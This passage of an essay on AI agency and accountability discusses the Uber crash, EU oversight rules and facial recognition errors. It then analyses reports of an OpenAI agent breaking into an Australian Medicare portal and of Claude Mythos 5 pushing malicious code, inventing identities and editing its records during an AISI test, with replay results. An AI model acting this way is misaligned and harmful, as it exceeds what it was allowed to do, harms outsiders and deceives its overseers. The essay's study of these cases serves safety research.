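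In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking by one second, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's own automatic braking while the software was driving. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

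The safety driver had been looking at her phone. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's term describes who was punished better than it describes how much control the driver had. The driver had a brake and a steering wheel, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had her alone watch a car that usually needed no help, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs. The board criticised the company for failing to deal with this problem. Both the driver and Uber were at fault, but only the driver got a criminal record.

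*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as signs that operators may be unable to understand a situation and retake control when automation fails. Some researchers suspect that a weakened sense of agency contributes to this problem. The flight simulator experiment can't confirm that, because none of its participants had to cope with a failure.

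### What the law asks of overseers

Keeping a "human in the loop" is a common answer to worries about automation. It assumes that human judgement can always override the machine, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice signs of failure, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

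These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system before anyone acts on it. Member states can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Without an exemption, the officer in the shopping street would need a colleague to confirm the match before stopping the woman, if the country allowed such a camera.

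How much this would help depends on how often people catch errors, and London's early trials of facial recognition provide some evidence. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex examined 42 alerts in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Operators rejected 16 and considered 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of the 26 people in the crowd, and identity checks showed that 14 of the remaining 22 were the wrong person.

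Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, the operators caught only 16 of 30 known errors, or 53%. The software was much worse then, and some officers may have seen a stop as a reasonable way to check. But if each officer catches half of the false alerts they judge, then two or three of the ten false alerts at the hypothetical camera's loose setting would get past two officers who judge independently, and five would get through if the second officer just trusts the first.

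Giving overseers more information doesn't necessarily make them better at this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice, including wrong advice, without making their joint decisions more accurate. Requiring people to think before they see or accept a recommendation reduced this overreliance, but users found it less convenient. A police force that wanted independent judgements could hide the similarity score from the second officer, though this would take more time. A duty to let overseers override the system does little if they have no time to do so, or if their managers complain whenever they do.

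### Starting with what people delegate

Willson proposed asking first what people delegate to algorithms, for what purpose and in what context, and then how this changes their lives and what they can know. Much of the evidence on delegation supports this order. Köbis and colleagues could compare how much people cheated when using a dial and when using a set of rules without deciding whether either program was an agent. Someone who wants less cheating can remove the dial without settling that question.

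The approach also fits how people seem to think about AI agents. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones, and less willing when they expected to lose the fulfilment of doing a task themselves. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. These answers were about imagined situations, though, and people who want the final say may still approve proposals without reading them after they have seen many.

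Studying the effects of delegation also requires asking what the recipient can do. A human clerk might refuse to falsify a tax return, but a program that reports die rolls according to a dial setting can't refuse. An AI agent might refuse one request and find an unexpected way to fulfil another. The capacities central to the machine-agency view therefore matter to Willson's question, even if we leave open whether the recipient should be called an "agent".

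It also matters who delegates. The police delegated face comparison to software, and the woman an officer stopped in the shopping street had no say in that decision. A study of only what the police gained or lost by delegating would leave her out.

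## What AI agents that exceeded their instructions show

In 2026, a research team at OpenAI asked one of the company's AI agents to study public spending on medicine. The agent searched the internet and reached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent tried different techniques to get the information it was looking for, gained unauthorised access and opened public and non-public files. Investigators have found no evidence that it reached personal information.

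Public information about the agent comes mostly from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and an OpenAI spokesperson. Even the date of the break-in is uncertain, since Coker puts it in June and AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. Little can therefore be learned from the case about how the agent worked.

The break-in shows more about the people involved. OpenAI said it learned of the break-in in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a general government mailbox, and the message reached the country's cyber security centre five days later. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare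 Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* reports that he raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. He addressed all of these complaints to OpenAI, and some concerned the delay, for which people were responsible however one views the agent.

### An attack during a safety test

The second case is much better documented. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, challenged seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake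 in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete by permitted means.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used several invented online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

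AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. The team found the transfers through general monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran. AISI admitted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree" and said it would work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review. AISI, a government body, had both run the test and investigated the attack, so it had to account for its own conduct as well as question the developer.

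Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Mythos 5's nine runs were not fully independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. One early attack could therefore have made later ones more likely.

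### Replaying the attack with different facts

During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for AISI to find out whether that belief explained it. A model on a long task regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.

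Given more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue instead, it kept attacking, including in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three, and an operator would certainly want none, but the fall from 25 to 3 is just as informative. Facts about the victim changed what Mythos 5 said but had no visible effect on its actions, while a prohibition stopped it most of the time.

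When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct date. All the clearly bad reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". The fact that all these reasons favored the same conclusion is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a poor argument for a true conclusion is easy to miss. The comparison with less capable Claude models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons than they did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

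The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, running each challenge several times for most models. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
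| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Claude models' low scores are also ambiguous because these models suspected more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, or whether they act as their developers intend. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree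 about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

### Whether Mythos 5 pursued a goal

Someone who thinks Mythos 5 was an agent can point to how its actions fitted together. The invented people were useful only for getting the code accepted, and the code was useful only for reaching the protected data. Nobody had specified any of these steps. When Mythos 5 held back in the simulated challenges, it usually cited obstacles, as one would expect of a system that drops plans that won't work.

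The replays support this view less than they first appear to. Under the causal definition, an agent should change its behaviour when its actions would have different effects. Mythos 5 received clarifications that the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but it continued every time. If the maintainer was uninvolved, taking over the project would probably not have led to the protected data, so a system that adjusted its means to its goal should have tried something else.

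Over the whole run, in which it tried many routes and abandoned some, Mythos 5 seems to me to have been a poor agent rather than no agent. People who have spent days on a plan also explain away evidence that it is pointless. But this reading makes the claim of agency harder to test. If both switching plans and refusing to switch count as evidence of a goal, the replays can't count against agency. A fairer test would tell the model that the data was somewhere else entirely and see whether it left the maintainer alone.

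### What people had chosen

On the human-agency view, people made the important decisions before the first run. AISI gave the models internet access, switched off the filters and assigned no one to watch. It also left out any instruction about outsiders, which it had thought unnecessary for models with alignment training. The best evidence for this view comes from the replays, in which a written prohibition prevented most of the attacks. The prohibition might have worked less well without the 16 clarifications that came with it, or better if it had been in the original instructions, where a model would normally find such a rule.

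These choices do not explain why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in a fifth of its runs while five other models never did. Defenders of the view can point to Anthropic, which trained the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence for this indirect, since they lacked information about the training. If they are right, the attack still resulted from a human decision, but the people who made it may not have expected anything like this. AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour of this kind and severity, but the next organisation to run such a test will know that it can happen.

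The attack also fits Fenoglio's account of why a program is not an agent. In that account, a party to a commitment has to bear the consequences when others withdraw their trust. After someone challenged its submission, Mythos 5 considered continuing under a new identity, and it had no reputation of its own to lose. The police can catch a human fraudster who changes names, but after AISI ended the run, only the people who had built and tested the model could be blamed.

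Mythos 5 called the attack harmful but carried it out, which also gives some support to Keshet's argument that language models commit themselves to nothing. The support is limited because the researchers questioned the model in one continuation of the summary and observed the attack in another.

The distributed view best explains the cooperation between runs. AISI had started the runs separately, and no person planned for one agent to supply accounts to another. The cooperation depended on a public website, a shared challenge and agents that could read each other's messages. The internet connection and the model's tendencies were also both necessary for what happened to outsiders. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without the connection, but five other models had the same connection and left outsiders alone. Because this comparison shows that replacing Mythos 5 would have prevented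 most of the trouble, the distributed view shouldn't keep anyone from singling out that model.

### "Rogue", "unsanctioned" and "dishonest"

Journalists attributed the same break-in to different actors. SBS News named the agent as the hacker in its headline, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), while AsiaOne attributed the breach to OpenAI in its own. The SBS headline is more informative about how the break-in happened, and AsiaOne's is more informative about who had to explain it.

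Reports of the British case varied more. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* uses "rogue" without qualification, while Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, puts it in quotation marks. The word suggests an agent that has abandoned its orders to follow its own plans. Mythos 5 was still working on the task AISI had given it, so the quotation marks are justified. The Record wrote that the agent had acted "all without human instruction", which is true of the fake identities, but AISI had set the challenge they were used for.

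Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote instead that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". That wording treats the model as equipment, like a lawnmower that throws a stone through a neighbour's window. It identifies the operator but leaves out that the model had invented people to argue its case.

The Record also reported that such incidents had raised questions about containment. Calling an incident a failure of containment treats the agent as a hazard, whether mindless like a virus or deliberate like a prisoner, and blames whoever should have kept it in. AISI denied that the model had escaped, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access. It called the behaviour "unsanctioned", which means that it went beyond what the testers had approved but leaves open whether the model knew this. In October, AISI (2026) wrote of "failures of model alignment", which places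 the fault in the model without implying that it meant any harm.

Anthropic's emphasis changed over the same months. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described "unauthorized actions" and noted that the model had deliberately been given internet access. Both statements drew attention to the testing, but in October the company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

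Dishonesty implies more agency than any of the other terms, since a broken thermometer can be wrong but not dishonest. The word reflected badly on Anthropic's own work because Anthropic had trained the product, even though a company might use such a word to shift blame onto its product. The earlier emphasis on internet access was more convenient for the company.

The ascription view can explain this mixture. Officials and journalists readily described the software as hacking and deceiving, but Albanese complained to Altman. In Timaite and Castelle's terms, people granted the agents flexibility and withheld accountability. Some of the mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues went further and assigned fault to an AI. The view is harder to apply to the fake identities. Anyone who took them for independent programmers was wrong about who was writing, and would have been wrong even if everyone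 on the project had believed the same thing.

### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s, several psychologists believed they had taught chimpanzees to use sign language. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, later studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that Nim had largely been imitating and responding to his teachers. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, published in 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warned that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, risked similar mistakes. They criticised the research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having weak theory and tending to attribute human traits to models.

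The July attack was at first only anecdotal evidence, but researchers later ran experiments with some of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. They ran 225 replays for each of several models and varied the number of clarifications. Most of the models attacked in at least some replays, so the behaviour was not confined to a single run.

The attack also weakens the common objection that a model may misbehave in such tests only because it recognises the scenario as fictional. Mythos 5 said its target was fictional when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found signs of models thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A model's statement that a scenario is fictional is therefore poor evidence that it would behave better in a real one.

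The warning about human traits still applies. Mythos 5 deceived people in pursuit of a goal that AISI had assigned, and we need not suppose that it had a secret one. Training could produce the pattern called "motivated reasoning" without the model wishing for anything. If developers reward finished tasks, and models that reason their way past objections finish more of them, training will reinforce that habit. AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent "understood" that its actions were real. After the replays, it is doubtful that this question has a single answer, because the model could say that its actions were real when asked, yet fail to use that fact when acting.

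### Losing control to systems that obey

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, also published in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system attacking anyone. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to listen to them. That reason weakens as AI systems take over the work. Competition discourages firms from holding back, because a firm that keeps its staff may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

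Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. Over twenty years that share falls to 20%, and most of the rest comes from a few companies that run automated services. Each decision to hand work over to a program saved money, and every program did what its operator asked. A general strike now threatens only a fifth of the budget, instead of most of it. Citizens can still vote, but the government has less to fear from ignoring them between elections.

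None of these steps requires a program with goals of its own. The argument depends on systems being good enough to replace people, which makes people less necessary. Some of these systems would probably count as agents on the machine-agency view, but the argument works equally well if they are only tools.

Control in this example may at first pass to the owners of the companies rather than be lost to humanity, and the worry would then be a fear of the people behind the algorithm. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition applies to owners too, since an owner who insists on making decisions personally may lose to one who delegates them. A stronger objection is that voters could tax the companies or limit what they automate while voters still have influence. Whether they would is a political question that an argument from incentives can't settle.

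AISI's report gives a small example of control weakening in this way. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. No program had persuaded anyone to leave the connection open. AISI had less control over its tests than it believed even before Mythos 5 contacted the maintainer.

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. AISI could end the attack within an hour because it could identify the runs and stop them. The government in the tax example has no single program to stop, and switching off every program would also shut down the services its citizens use. It would have to decide much earlier which work to keep assigning to people, while each program was behaving exactly as its operators wished.
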